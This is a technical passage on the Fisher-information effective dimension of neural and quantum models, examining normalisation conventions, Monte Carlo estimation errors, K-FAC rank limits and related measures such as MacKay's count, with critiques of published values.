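Even with an exact Fisher matrix, ED also depends on five choices: the rescaling of $F$, the value of $n$, the constant $\gamma$, the region of parameters to average over, and whether to divide the result by $d$. The rescaling matters most for what ED means, because it discards the overall size of the network's sensitivity.

### What trace normalisation removes

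Trace normalisation sets the average eigenvalue to 1, which makes $1/\kappa$ a relative threshold. A direction counts if its original eigenvalue is well above $1/\kappa$ times the original average, however large or small that average is.

Normalisation makes ED less closely tied to what a dataset can resolve. Suppose every eigenvalue of $F$ is one millionth and there are 60,000 observations. Moving the weights a distance of 1 along any eigenvector changes the total divergence by only $\tfrac12\times10^{-6}\times60{,}000 = 0.03$, far too little to detect. Every direction still counts as active in ED because all the eigenvalues equal the average.

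In exchange, as Berezniuk and colleagues point out, ED does not depend on the scale of the parameters. In their 2021 paper, Abbas and colleagues describe the property more broadly, as insensitivity to multiplying a network's weights by a constant. That is correct for a ReLU regression network without biases, where the multiplication scales all the gradients equally. In a classifier, larger weights also make the softmax probabilities more extreme, by an amount that differs between inputs, so the spectrum can change shape and ED with it. (Rescaling one layer against another can change ED too.)

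ED does not determine the original trace, so a paper has to report the trace separately to describe the amount of sensitivity.

### The scale factor, n and γ

The data size $n$ and the constant $\gamma$ enter ED only through $\kappa$. For $n=60{,}000$ and $\gamma=1$,

$$\kappa = \frac{60{,}000}{2\pi\times 11.002} \approx 868, \qquad \log\kappa \approx 6.77, \qquad \frac1\kappa \approx 0.00115.$$

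The threshold is thus about a thousandth of the average eigenvalue. It is soft, so a direction exactly at the threshold still adds 0.10 to ED.

Lowering $\gamma$ has the same effect as having less data, so $n$ is a poor guide to the resolution unless $\gamma$ is also given. The 2021 paper by Abbas and colleagues uses $\gamma=1$ in its experiments but $\gamma=0.003$ in its numerical check of the generalisation bound. The check computes ED for a digit classifier with about 100,000 parameters, using values of $n$ from 500,000 to 10 million, although the training set has 60,000 images. Over that range, ED rises from 23,474 to 33,933 and $\kappa$ from 18 to 296. Even the largest $n$ gives a coarser resolution than the experiments, where $\kappa$ is 868, so the two sets of ED values are not comparable.

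Other work sets the scale differently. The effective-dimension code in Qiskit (2022), an open-source toolkit for quantum computing, has no $\gamma$ and so fixes it at 1. *Quantum Neural Networks for Cloud Cover Parameterizations in Climate Models* (2025) also omits $\gamma$, and sets $n$ to the number of inputs used to estimate $F$, which was 9 million. This gives $\kappa\approx 89{,}000$. The study compared these ED values with the training of networks that learned from 100,000 examples, and setting $n$ to that number would give $\kappa\approx 1{,}400$. Using more inputs should make the estimate of $F$ more accurate, but here it also changes $\kappa$, and therefore the effective dimension being estimated.

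Small differences in $n$ matter much less. Abbas and colleagues also use 60,000 for CIFAR-10, whose standard training set has 50,000 images, but correcting this would only lower $\log\kappa$ from 6.77 to 6.60. The simplest way to avoid confusion from all these conventions is to report $\kappa$ itself.

### Why an even spectrum gives the largest value

Once the trace is fixed, only the shape of the spectrum can affect ED at a given $\kappa$. The logarithm is a concave function, meaning that it bends downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. Applied to the eigenvalues of $\bar F$ at a single point, where they average 1, this gives

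$$\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\log(1+\kappa\bar\lambda_i)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\kappa\cdot\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d\bar\lambda_i\Big)=\log(1+\kappa).$$

The two sides are equal only if all the eigenvalues are equal, so the log-determinant, and with it ED, is largest in that case.

The slope of $\log(1+\kappa\lambda)$, which is $\kappa/(1+\kappa\lambda)$, determines how much the log-determinant rises when the eigenvalues become more even. With $\kappa=868$, the slope is about 90 at $\lambda=0.01$ and about 0.1 at $\lambda=9.91$. Shifting a little sensitivity from the strong direction to the weak one therefore adds almost 900 times as much to the log-determinant as it removes.

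Because of normalisation, ED can fall when a network becomes more sensitive. For example, a network with 100 parameters and Fisher eigenvalues all equal to 1 has an ED of 100. If one eigenvalue rises to 1,000 and the others stay the same, the trace grows from 100 to 1,099. Normalisation then shrinks the 99 unchanged eigenvalues to 0.09, and ED drops to 66.

Pastori, Eyring and Schwabe (2025), in *Fisher Information, Training and Bias in Fourier Regression Models*, found the same dependence on shape in a family of models they could analyse exactly. The output of each model is a sum of fixed functions of the input. Each function has a strength $s_\rho$, which controls how far the parameters can move the output along that function. The Fisher matrix contains the squares of these strengths. Normalisation cancels their total, so ED depends on how quickly the strengths decay. To summarise the decay,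 they scaled the strengths so that their squares summed to 1, then added up their fourth powers. For $D$ functions, this sum is $1/D$ if the strengths are all equal and 1 if only one is nonzero. In simulations with randomly drawn models, ED fell as the sum rose towards 1.

So after trace normalisation, ED measures how evenly sensitivity is spread and not how much of it there is.

### Four spectra with the same trace

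The table shows ED for four spectra with $d=100$ and trace 100. It assumes that $F$ is constant over the region and that $\gamma=1$.

| Eigenvalues of $\bar F$ | Rank | ED, $n=1{,}000$ | ED, $n=60{,}000$ | ED, $n=10^9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 equal to 1 | 100 | 101.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 at 9.91, 90 at 0.01 | 100 | 23.3 | 43.6 | 75.3 |
| 30 at 3.33, 70 at 0 | 30 | 41.6 | 35.3 | 32.3 |
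| 10 at 10, 90 at 0 | 10 | 17.4 | 13.4 | 11.5 |

The second and fourth spectra have almost the same large eigenvalues. The whole difference between their EDs at $n=60{,}000$, 43.6 and 13.4, comes from ninety directions a thousandth as strong as the top ten. Each of these weak directions adds only about a third of a dimension, but together they add 30, more than twice as much as the ten strong ones. In a real network with millions of weak directions, ED can therefore depend mainly on the small eigenvalues, which are the hardest to measure.

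The choice of scale also matters. With the original $n/2\pi$, the second spectrum has an ED of 57.4 at $n=60{,}000$ instead of 43.6.

### Why ED can exceed the rank

A matrix with ten non-zero eigenvalues has ten active directions at most, yet the last row gives 13.4. To see why, let $r$ eigenvalues be equal and the rest zero. Normalisation sets each of the $r$ eigenvalues to $d/r$, so

$$\mathrm{ED} = \frac{r\log(1+\kappa d/r)}{\log\kappa} \;\approx\; r\left(1+\frac{\log(d/r)}{\log\kappa}\right).$$

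For $d=100$ and $r=10$, the excess is $\log 10/\log 868 = 0.34$ per direction, which raises the ED from 10 to 13.4. A side that is $\sqrt\kappa$ boxes long counts as one dimension in the ED. When most directions are flat, the normalisation stretches the remaining sides beyond this length, so each counts as more than one dimension.

The excess grows with the number of idle parameters. A network with ten million parameters and 10,000 equally active directions would have an ED of about 20,200 at $\kappa=868$, roughly twice the number of active directions. ED is therefore not a literal count of directions at finite $n$.

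Several sources nevertheless state that ED cannot exceed the number of parameters. According to the later version of the 2020 paper by Abbas and colleagues, dividing by $d$ keeps ED between 0 and 1, and the Qiskit tutorial gives its range as 0 to $d$. Pastori and colleagues prove that the rank of $F$ in their models is at most the number of basis functions, and infer that ED is too. These limits hold only as $n\to\infty$. At finite $n$, ED slightly exceeds the limit in the first row of the table, and exceeds it by much more when $\gamma$ is small. With $n=60{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.003$, which the definition allows, $\kappa$ is 2.6 and a hundred equal eigenvalues give an ED of 134.

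The proofs of Abbas and colleagues allow for the excess. A footnote in the first version of the 2020 paper bounds ED by $d$ plus a constant divided by $\log n$, and the appendix to the 2021 paper has a similar bound in terms of the maximal rank.

The formula for $r$ equal eigenvalues also gives the largest ED possible for any spectrum with trace $d$ and rank $r$, by the same concavity argument. This limit can be used to check published values. For a CIFAR-10 network with about ten million parameters, Abbas and colleagues report a local ED of 2.19 million. With ten classes, a Fisher matrix averaged over 60,000 images has rank at most 540,000, which limits its ED to about 773,000. The reported value is nearly three times that. It must come from K-FAC, the approximation they used for $F$, which builds each layer's block from two small matrices. The rank of each block is the product of the ranks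 of those two matrices, so it can be far higher than the rank of $F$ itself can be with this many images. The 2.19 million is therefore not the ED of the Fisher matrix on those images, though it may still be useful for comparing networks measured in the same way.

### Slow convergence and changing ranks

Going from 60,000 observations to a billion raises the second spectrum's ED from 43.6 to 75.3, still far from its limit of 100. Its ED would reach 90 at a $\kappa$ of about $10^{17}$. The two spectra with zero eigenvalues approach their limits from above, so more data lowers their ED.

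These opposite movements can reverse a ranking. At $n=1{,}000$, the spectrum with thirty active directions has a much higher ED than the one with ten strong and ninety weak directions. The order changes at about $n=20{,}000$, when the ninety weak directions add enough to put the second spectrum ahead. Which ranking is appropriate depends on whether directions with a hundredth of the average sensitivity should count, so a claim that one architecture has a higher ED than another needs a stated $\kappa$ or a curve over many values of $n$.

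The tutorial for Qiskit has such a curve for a small quantum model with six parameters. The global ED is 4.67 at $n=5{,}000$, 4.95 at 60,000 and 5.21 at one million. These values also limit how fast the curve can rise from there. Whatever the spectrum, the shortfall $d-\mathrm{ED}$ multiplied by $\log\kappa$ never decreases as $\kappa$ grows, because

$$d\log\kappa-\log\det(I+\kappa\bar F) = -\log\det\Big(\bar F+\frac1\kappa I\Big),$$

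and the right-hand side can only increase as the added term shrinks. (The same holds after averaging over a region.) At one million observations the product is 7.36. ED can therefore reach 5.9 only if $\log\kappa$ is at least 73.6, which means a $\kappa$ of roughly $10^{32}$.

Even the limit of ED with unlimited data can be hard to determine, because a weak direction counts fully and an exactly flat one doesn't count at all. For classical networks with 40 parameters, Abbas and colleagues found that most eigenvalues were of order $10^{-14}$. This is close to the computer's rounding error, so the calculation can't show which kind of direction these are. At any realistic $n$, neither kind adds anything to ED, which is an argument for using it at finite $n$ despite its excesses.

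### The region and its average trace

Because $F$ varies with the parameters of a neural network, global ED usually depends on the region it averages over. Abbas and colleagues draw parameters from the cube $[-1,1]^d$. They mention that $[-2\pi,2\pi]^d$ is another convention for quantum models and that the choice affects the results. Qiskit's code draws from $[0,1]^d$ by default, although its documentation cites Abbas and colleagues for the definition. For a model with 40 parameters, Qiskit's default region has about one trillionth of the volume of the cube in the paper.

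The region also fixes the constant in the trace normalisation, because the definition divides $F(\theta)$ by the average trace over the whole region rather than by the trace at $\theta$. The normalised trace is therefore above $d$ where the network is more sensitive than average and below $d$ where it is less sensitive. The average of $\sqrt{\det(I+\kappa\bar F)}$ then amplifies this difference. If $r$ directions are well resolved, doubling $F$ at some point multiplies that point's weight in the average by about $2^{r/2}$, which is about a million for $r = 40$.

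A large trace in one place can also push other places below the threshold. For example, a region with $d=100$ might have two equal halves, one with a perfectly even spectrum and the other with a trace 99 times larger but only ten active directions. With $\kappa=868$, normalising at each point separately would give an ED of 99.8, because the even half would dominate. Normalising by the average trace instead gives 42.8, because the larger trace dominates that average and shrinks the even half's eigenvalues to 0.02. Global ED therefore depends on both the evenness of the spectrum and how the trace varies across the region. It can even exceed the single-point maximum. If the spectrum is even everywhere but the trace is 19 times larger in one half than in the other, ED is 109.

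The local version in Qiskit uses a single set of parameters and normalises the trace at that point, so values from different stages of training are normalised separately. In the tutorial, a six-parameter quantum classifier has a local ED of 0.71 per parameter before training and 0.42 afterwards, at $n=5{,}000$. The tutorial explains this as the trained model needing fewer of its parameters, though it warns that some models may behave differently. Because of the separate normalisation, the drop shows only that sensitivity became less even. The five weaker directions may have become flatter, or the strongest may have become steeper while the others stayed the same.

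To make two global values comparable, a paper has to state the region, the distribution of the draws and whether the trace is averaged or computed separately at each point. For local values, it has to give the radius of the ball or say that the calculation used one point.

### Dividing by the number of parameters

The last choice is whether to report ED or the normalised ED, which is ED divided by $d$. Abbas and colleagues describe this ratio as the proportion of active parameters. It allows comparisons between networks of different sizes, but it measures something different from ED. A larger network can have a higher ED and a lower normalised ED than a smaller one.

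The fourth spectrum in the table shows this. It has ten equally active directions among 100 parameters, and at $n=60{,}000$ its ED is 13.4 and its normalised ED is 0.134. Adding 900 parameters that have no effect on the output leaves the network with the same predictions and the same ten ways to change them. But ED rises to 16.8, because the normalisation now stretches the active directions further, and normalised ED falls to 0.017. Whether the network appears to have gained or lost capacity therefore depends on which of the two measures is used.

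Abbas and colleagues plot normalised ED, which is ED divided by the number of parameters, against network size and find that it declines as the networks grow. Their digit classifiers range from 20,000 to 100,000 parameters and their CIFAR-10 networks from 500,000 to ten million. ED itself is therefore higher for the largest network than for the smallest unless normalised ED falls by more than a factor of five for the digit classifiers or twenty for the CIFAR-10 networks. They interpret the decline as growing redundancy, which is reasonable because a smaller share of the parameters is active. But their generalisation bound uses ED itself, so a fall in normalised ED does not by itself make the bound tighter.

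## Estimating the effective dimension by Monte Carlo

The definition of ED averages over a space with one dimension for each network parameter, so researchers estimate the average by Monte Carlo. They draw parameter settings at random, compute the Fisher matrix at each one on a sample of inputs, and combine the results. The calculation takes little code, but several common shortcuts change the answer, sometimes by a factor of two or more.

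### The procedure

These steps follow Qiskit's code.

1. Draw $M$ parameter vectors $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ uniformly from the chosen region.
2. Draw $N$ inputs. Qiskit takes them from a standard normal distribution unless the user supplies data, and uses the same inputs for every parameter vector.
3. For each parameter vector and input, compute the probability $p_y$ of every outcome $y$ and its gradient, and add up $\nabla p_y\nabla p_y^\top/p_y$ over the outcomes.
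4. Average these matrices over the inputs to get $F(\theta_j)$.
5. Average the traces over all the parameter vectors, and multiply every $F(\theta_j)$ by $d$ divided by this average to get $\bar F(\theta_j)$.
6. Find the eigenvalues $\bar\lambda_i$ of $\bar F(\theta_j)$ and compute $z_j = \frac12\sum_i\log(1+\kappa\bar\lambda_i)$.
7. Let $\zeta$ be the largest of the $z_j$, and combine them:

$$\mathrm{ED} \approx \frac{2}{\log\kappa}\Big(\zeta + \log\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M e^{z_j-\zeta}\Big).$$

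Step 3 averages exactly over the model's own labels, because outcome $y$ has weight $p_y$ and $\nabla\log p_y = \nabla p_y/p_y$. The division fails if $p_y = 0$. With many classes, the sum takes a lot of computation. Drawing labels at random from the model's predictions instead, as Abbas and colleagues did in 2020, takes less. For regression with fixed noise, the sum reduces to the outer product of the output's gradient with itself.

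The quantity $z_j$ is the logarithm of $\sqrt{\det(I+\kappa\bar F)}$. Computing the determinant and then taking the logarithm soon fails because $e^z$ is too large for a standard 64-bit number once $z$ passes 709. A $z$ of 709 corresponds to an ED of only 210 at $\kappa=868$. Step 7 avoids the problem by subtracting the largest $z$ before exponentiating, a rearrangement that Abbas and colleagues give in their 2021 paper. For example, if the three values of $z$ are 995, 1,000 and 1,002, the bracket equals 1,001.03.

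Qiskit takes the log-determinant from a matrix factorisation and never computes the eigenvalues. Computing them takes more computation time, but they show the rank of $F$ and the shape of the spectrum, which helps in finding mistakes.

Qiskit's default settings are unusable for a real measurement because they draw only one parameter vector and one input. If the model has two outcomes, their gradients are equal and opposite, so $F$ has rank 1. Normalisation then sets its only non-zero eigenvalue to $d$, and the result is $\log(1+\kappa d)/\log\kappa$, which depends only on $\kappa$ and $d$. Any two-outcome model with six parameters therefore gets an ED of 1.40 at $n=5{,}000$.

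The code also stores a separate $d\times d$ matrix for every combination of parameter vector and input, so large samples need a lot of memory. With 100 parameters, 100 parameter vectors and 100 inputs, the matrices take up 800 megabytes. Keeping a running average over the inputs would reduce this to 8 megabytes.

### Too few inputs

Published sample sizes vary widely. For models with up to 100 parameters, Abbas and colleagues used 100 parameter vectors and drew inputs from a Gaussian distribution. They report that a sensitivity analysis supported this number of vectors, and they expect larger models to need more. *Quantum Neural Networks for Cloud Cover Parameterizations in Climate Models* used 200 parameter vectors and nine million inputs for models with 109 to 119 parameters. In *A Quantum-Classical Surrogate Model for the Collision Operator*, Birk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2026) trained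 small quantum circuits to replace one step of a fluid simulation. They computed ED from 50 parameter vectors and ten inputs, with $n=100{,}000$.

Ten inputs are too few for these circuits. Each circuit has a single measured output, so each input adds at most 1 to the rank of $F$, and the rank cannot exceed ten. The circuits have up to 378 trainable angles, by the paper's formula for counting gates. If the trace is about the same at every draw, the formula for the largest ED at a given rank gives a maximum of 10.8 for a circuit with 18 angles and 15.0 for one with 378, or 0.60 and 0.04 per parameter. Birk and colleagues found that ED grew more slowly than the number of parameters, but ten inputs would produce this pattern even if every parameter were active.

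The error does not disappear as soon as there are enough inputs for full rank. Consider a linear regression with 100 parameters and uncorrelated standard Gaussian inputs. The exact $F$ is the identity matrix, and ED is 100. In a finite sample some directions look stronger than they are and others weaker, so the spectrum is less even and ED is lower. The Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices of this type, gives these estimates at $\kappa=868$:

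| Number of inputs | Estimated ED |
|---|---|
| 10 | 13 |
| 30 | 35 |
| 100 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 99 |

Even a hundred inputs for a hundred parameters leave ED 14% too low.

Inputs with occasional extreme values need larger samples. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2026) gives an example with one weight close to zero, where $F$ is a quarter of the mean squared input. The sampling error then depends on the fourth power of the input. With 100 inputs, the standard error is 14% of the true value if the inputs are Gaussian and 79% if they come from a heavy-tailed Student's $t$ distribution with 4.1 degrees of freedom. It grows without limit as the degrees of freedom approach 4.

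When there are too few inputs, ED usually keeps rising as more are added. Drawing more parameter vectors does not help if they all share the same inputs, as they do in Qiskit. The only remedy is to increase $N$ until ED levels off.

### An average dominated by its largest term

Step 7 averages $e^z$ rather than $z$, so a few parameter vectors with large $z$ can determine the result. Suppose $z$ is normally distributed over the region, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The exact value of the bracket in step 7 is then $\mu+\sigma^2/2$, and nearly all of the average comes from parameter vectors with $z$ close to $\mu+\sigma^2$. But the largest $z$ in $M$ draws is only about $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$. If $\sigma$ is greater than $\sqrt{2\log M}$, the sample probably contains no vectors with $z$ near $\mu+\sigma^2$, and the estimate is unreliable.

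This limit is 2.8 for 50 draws, 3.0 for 100, 3.3 for 200 and 3.7 for 1,000, so drawing more vectors hardly raises it. A standard deviation of 10 would require about $e^{50}$ draws, or $5\times10^{21}$.

The estimate is too low on average for any number of draws, because the logarithm is concave. The error becomes large above the limit. With $\sigma=10$ and 100 draws, the bracket is typically near $\mu+21$ instead of $\mu+50$, so the estimated ED is almost nine too low at $\kappa=868$.

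Real models can easily exceed the limit. With 40 well-resolved directions, a trace that varies by 15% between draws is enough to give $\sigma=3$.

The mean of $M$ positive numbers is at least the largest of them divided by $M$, so an ED from 100 draws at $\kappa=868$ is at most $2\log100/\log868 \approx 1.4$ below the value for the largest draw alone. This gap is small for a model with 40 parameters, so the "global" ED involves little averaging and is in practice close to the maximum over the sample.

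The bias can also distort comparisons. The cloud-cover study found that the Fisher spectrum varied more from draw to draw for its classical network than for its quantum ones. If $z$ also varies more for the classical network, that network's ED is probably underestimated by more than the quantum networks' EDs.

The problem can be detected from the standard deviation of the $z_j$ and the largest term's share of the sum. If one draw accounts for most of the sum, repeating the calculation with new draws will give a noticeably different ED, and increasing $M$ will tend to raise it. With enough parameters, the logarithm of an average is also hard to estimate in small regions, though the error may then be too small to matter.

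### Labels from the data instead of the model

Using the dataset's labels in step 3 gives the gradient covariance $C$ instead of $F$. Kunstner and colleagues criticised this substitution, and a larger sample does not correct it.

In a trained classifier, $C$ gives far more weight to badly fitted examples than $F$ does. Suppose a two-class model assigns the correct label a probability $p$ of 0.99 for one example and 0.9999 for another. Contributions to $C$ are proportional to $(1-p)^2$, so the first example counts 10,000 times as much as the second. Contributions to $F$ are proportional to $p(1-p)$, so the first counts only 99 times as much. The spectrum of $C$ may therefore describe the few examples that the network has not quite learned. Trace normalisation hides this, because it scales the trace back up to $d$ however small $C$ has become.

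Sun compared the diagonal entries of $C$ and $F$ in six classifiers built on pretrained networks. The relative error averaged 17% for both image classifiers, and 59% and 115% for two text classifiers. For a third text classifier and a speech classifier, the error averaged more than fifty times the true value. Entries with true values close to zero can dominate such an average, so the largest figures may not describe a typical entry. Still, the error varies unpredictably between models.

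Abbas and colleagues (2021) assume that the "empirical Fisher", which here appears to mean $C$, approximates $F$, and they acknowledge that this does not always hold. To address this, they prove that ED is a continuous function of $F$, so small errors in $F$ cause small errors in ED. However, their bound contains the reciprocal of the average of $\sqrt{\det\bar F}$, and they note that the theorem is informative only when this average is positive. The average is zero for their own networks, which use leaky ReLU units. These units have the same rescaling symmetry as ReLU units, so $F$ has a zero eigenvalue almost everywhere and the bound is infinite.

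### K-FAC and the single-point shortcut

The Fisher matrix of a network with ten million parameters has a hundred trillion entries. For networks of this size, Abbas and colleagues use K-FAC, which keeps one block per layer and discards the entries that link different layers. Let $a$ be the vector of inputs to a layer and $b$ the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the layer's outputs, before the activation function. The exact block and the approximation are

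$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes bb^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[bb^\top\big],$$

where the Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The approximation treats $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ as uncorrelated.

The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are the products of the two matrices' eigenvalues. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, we can therefore get all one million eigenvalues of the block by finding the eigenvalues of two matrices of size 1,000 and multiplying each eigenvalue of one by each eigenvalue of the other.

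But this also creates active directions that the data do not contain. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights. If the data consist of two equally common examples, one with $a=b=(1,0)$ and the other with $a=b=(0,1)$, the exact block has eigenvalues $\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0,0$. In the approximation, both averages are half the identity matrix, so all four eigenvalues are $\tfrac14$. The trace is the same, but at $\kappa=868$ ED rises from 2.2 to 4.0.

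Discarding the links between layers can also raise a single-point ED, but never lower it. This removes the off-diagonal blocks of the matrix, which leaves the trace unchanged. By Fischer's inequality, the determinant of a positive definite matrix is at most the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks, so the log-determinant either rises or stays the same.

The other shortcut is to compute local ED from the trained parameters alone, without averaging over the ball around them. Abbas and colleagues tested this "midpoint" approximation on a CIFAR-10 network with about ten million parameters. Normalised ED was 0.218156 at the midpoint and 0.218158 with 1,000 draws from the ball.

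The agreement was certain in advance, because the ball was so small. Its radius was $1/\sqrt{60{,}000}\approx0.0041$, the value that the definition requires the radius to exceed. In ten million dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface. A step of length 0.0041 in a random direction moves each weight by about

$$\frac{0.0041}{\sqrt{10^7}} \approx 1.3\times10^{-6}.$$

Such tiny changes leave the network practically the same, so the test does not show whether the midpoint would suffice for a larger ball.

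The published values also show that 1,000 draws were too few to estimate the average over the ball accurately. For that sample, the bracket in step 7 is about 160 higher than the mean of $z$. If $z$ is roughly normal, this implies a standard deviation of around 50, far above the limit of 3.7. The error hardly matters here because the missing correction $\sigma^2/2$ would be about 1,250, while $z$ is 7.4 million.

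### Checking a result against the rank limit

The ED of 2.19 million that Abbas and colleagues report for the CIFAR-10 network is, as shown earlier, more than an exact $F$ allows for 60,000 images. The limit for $C$ is lower still, because its rank cannot exceed the number of examples. With $\kappa=868$ and $d=10{,}036{,}400$ (the reported ED divided by its normalised value), the two limits are:

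| Matrix | Largest rank | Largest ED | Largest normalised ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact $C$, 60,000 examples | 60,000 | 105,000 | 0.011 |
| Exact $F$, same inputs, ten classes | 540,000 | 773,000 | 0.077 |

The reported value is 21 times the limit for $C$. Even if the labels came from the model, at least 1.4 million of the dimensions must be due to K-FAC.

The larger K-FAC value cannot serve as a count of active directions unless someone checks the approximation. Its additional directions come from treating $aa^\top$ and $bb^\top$ as uncorrelated, and the images provide no separate evidence for them. K-FAC might still come closer to the true $F$ than the exact matrix for 60,000 images does, because $F$ is defined as an average over all possible inputs and has no such rank limit.

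K-FAC may also distort comparisons between networks, because it may inflate ED by different factors at different widths, and Abbas and colleagues changed network size by varying width. The rank check cannot detect this in small networks. On 60,000 images with ten classes, the Fisher matrix of a network with 100,000 parameters could have full rank, so the check rules out almost nothing. The direct test is to compute ED with and without K-FAC on the same inputs, using networks of several widths that are small enough for both calculations.

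### Methods for larger networks

For a modest sample of inputs, ED can be exact even in a large network. Multiply the log-likelihood gradient for each input and class by the square root of the class's probability, and make these vectors the rows of a matrix $A$. Then $F=A^\top A/N$, and

$$\det\Big(I+\frac{\kappa}{N} A^\top A\Big) = \det\Big(I+\frac{\kappa}{N} AA^\top\Big)$$

after the usual rescaling of the trace. The matrix on the right has one row per input and class, whatever the number of parameters. A thousand images with ten classes give a matrix with 10,000 rows, which an ordinary computer can handle, though filling it takes 10,000 gradients. The result still has the low rank of a small sample.

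Stochastic Lanczos quadrature can use far more inputs. Since $\log\det(I+\kappa\bar F)=\mathrm{tr}\log(I+\kappa\bar F)$, it estimates the trace by Hutchinson's method, which draws random vectors $v$ with entries $1$ or $-1$ and averages $v^\top\log(I+\kappa\bar F)\,v$. The Lanczos algorithm approximates this expression from repeated products of $\bar F$ with a vector. Automatic differentiation can compute these products without storing $\bar F$, so the method doesn't have to discard the links between layers or assume a Kronecker structure. The algorithm may need many steps when the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude, so it helps to increase both the number of steps and the number of random vectors until the result stops changing.

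Sun proposes a cheaper random estimate of $F$ itself. Give every input and class a random sign $\xi_{xy}$ and form

$$h = \sum_x\sum_y \xi_{xy}\,\sqrt{p(y|x)}\,\log p(y|x),$$

treating the square root as a constant when differentiating. If $u$ is the gradient of $h$, then $uu^\top$ equals the Fisher matrix on average, summed over the inputs. The random signs cancel the products between different inputs and classes. One backward pass gives $u$, and its squared length is an unbiased estimate of the trace. The standard deviation of each diagonal entry is at most $\sqrt2$ times the true value.

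In the six tests above, Sun applied the method to 128 batches of 64 inputs and got average errors of 11% to 22% on the diagonal. This took about as much computation as $C$. An exact calculation took one backward pass per input and class, or about 819,000 passes for the image classifiers with 100 classes.

The estimate is nevertheless unsuitable for the log-determinant, because $uu^\top$ has rank 1. In a network with ten million parameters, the ED computed from it at $\kappa=868$ is 3.4 whatever the network has learned. Averaging $S$ independent estimates raises the rank only to $S$. An unbiased estimate of $F$ also does not give an unbiased estimate of ED, since the logarithm is not linear. The method is better suited to the trace normalisation in step 5.

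Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, keep the links between layers by approximating the whole matrix with a sum of Kronecker products and then inserting the exact diagonal. They aim to predict which layers of a language model are most sensitive to compression. With a single Kronecker product, the calculation takes about 40 minutes on one GPU for a billion-parameter model.

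Using this approximation for ED would be risky. Yusupov and colleagues build it from $C$-type gradients, and in a test with 8,000 parameters its $R^2$ against the true Hessian was only 0.42, even with sixteen Kronecker products. For the billion-parameter model they used gradients from 20 batches, so the exact matrix built from those gradients would have rank at most 20. As with K-FAC, most of the log-determinant would come from the approximation. Inserting the exact diagonal could also produce negative eigenvalues, and $\log(1+\kappa\lambda)$ is undefined when $\lambda$ is below $-1/\kappa$.

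### What to report

For a reader to be able to check or reproduce an ED value, a paper needs to give:

- $\kappa$, together with $n$ and $\gamma$;
- the number of parameters, inputs and classes, and the largest ED that these allow;
- whether the labels came from the model or the data, and whether the calculation summed over classes or drew labels at random;
- the region and the number of parameter vectors drawn from it, or a statement that the calculation used a single point;
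- the average trace before normalisation;
- the standard deviation of $z$ and the share of the largest draw in the sum;
- the value of ED with half the inputs, and with half the parameter vectors;
- any approximation of $F$, with a comparison against the exact matrix on a smaller network.

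## Other ways to count active directions

Papers call several quantities "effective dimension", and these can differ by a factor of ten on the same matrix. Each is computed from a particular matrix and has its own threshold for counting a direction as active. In the table, $\lambda$ is an eigenvalue, $\bar\lambda$ is an eigenvalue after trace normalisation, and $F$ is constant over the region. The log-determinant ED comes first, for comparison.

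| Measure | Formula | Usual matrix | Which directions count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinant ED | $\sum\log(1+\kappa\bar\lambda)/\log\kappa$ | $F$, trace-normalised | Those above $1/\kappa$ of the average |
| MacKay's count | $\sum\lambda/(\lambda+\alpha)$ | $H$ of the training loss | Those above a fixed $\alpha$ |
| Trace ratio | $\sum\lambda/\lambda_{\max}$ | $F$ | Those comparable with the strongest |
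| Rank | Number of non-zero $\lambda$ | $F$ or $H$ | All that are not exactly flat |
| Two-scale effective dimension | $\zeta d+\sum\log(1+\varepsilon^{\zeta-1}\sqrt{\bar\lambda})/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $F$, trace-normalised | Those above $\varepsilon^{2(1-\zeta)}$ of the average, plus a share $\zeta$ of all parameters |
| Twice the learning coefficient | $2\ell$ | None; it uses the loss itself | Flat directions too, in part, if the loss rises along them eventually |

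### MacKay's count

The physicist David MacKay introduced his count to neural networks in 1992, as the number of parameters that the data have determined:

$$N(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\alpha}.$$

An eigenvalue far above $\alpha$ adds about one to the count, an eigenvalue equal to $\alpha$ adds a half, and one far below adds almost nothing. In *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020) applied the count to the Hessian of modern networks and called it "effective dimensionality". It is also known as the soft rank in work on flat minima.

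The threshold comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that before seeing any data we give each parameter of a linear regression a variance of $1/\alpha$. If the noise has variance 1, data with curvature $\lambda$ along some direction reduce the variance there to $1/(\lambda+\alpha)$. The data have then removed a fraction

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{\lambda+\alpha}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha}$$

of the initial uncertainty, and the count adds up these fractions. In a linear model with fewer examples than parameters, the count cannot exceed the number of examples, because the data leave all other directions untouched.

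In this derivation, $\lambda$ is computed from the loss summed over the examples. For the average loss, the matching threshold is $\alpha/n$, which falls as the number of examples $n$ grows, much as $1/\kappa$ does in ED. Using the average loss with a fixed threshold removes this dependence on the amount of data.

For a neural network, the argument also has to approximate the uncertainty about the weights as a Gaussian centred on the trained values, and those values must be at a minimum. Elsewhere $H$ can have negative eigenvalues, for which the formula gives meaningless results. For example, an eigenvalue of $-0.9\alpha$ adds $-9$ to the count, and one of $-1.1\alpha$ adds 11. Maddox and colleagues also limit comparisons to networks with the same parameterisation, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change the Hessian without changing any prediction.

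### The trace ratio and the rank

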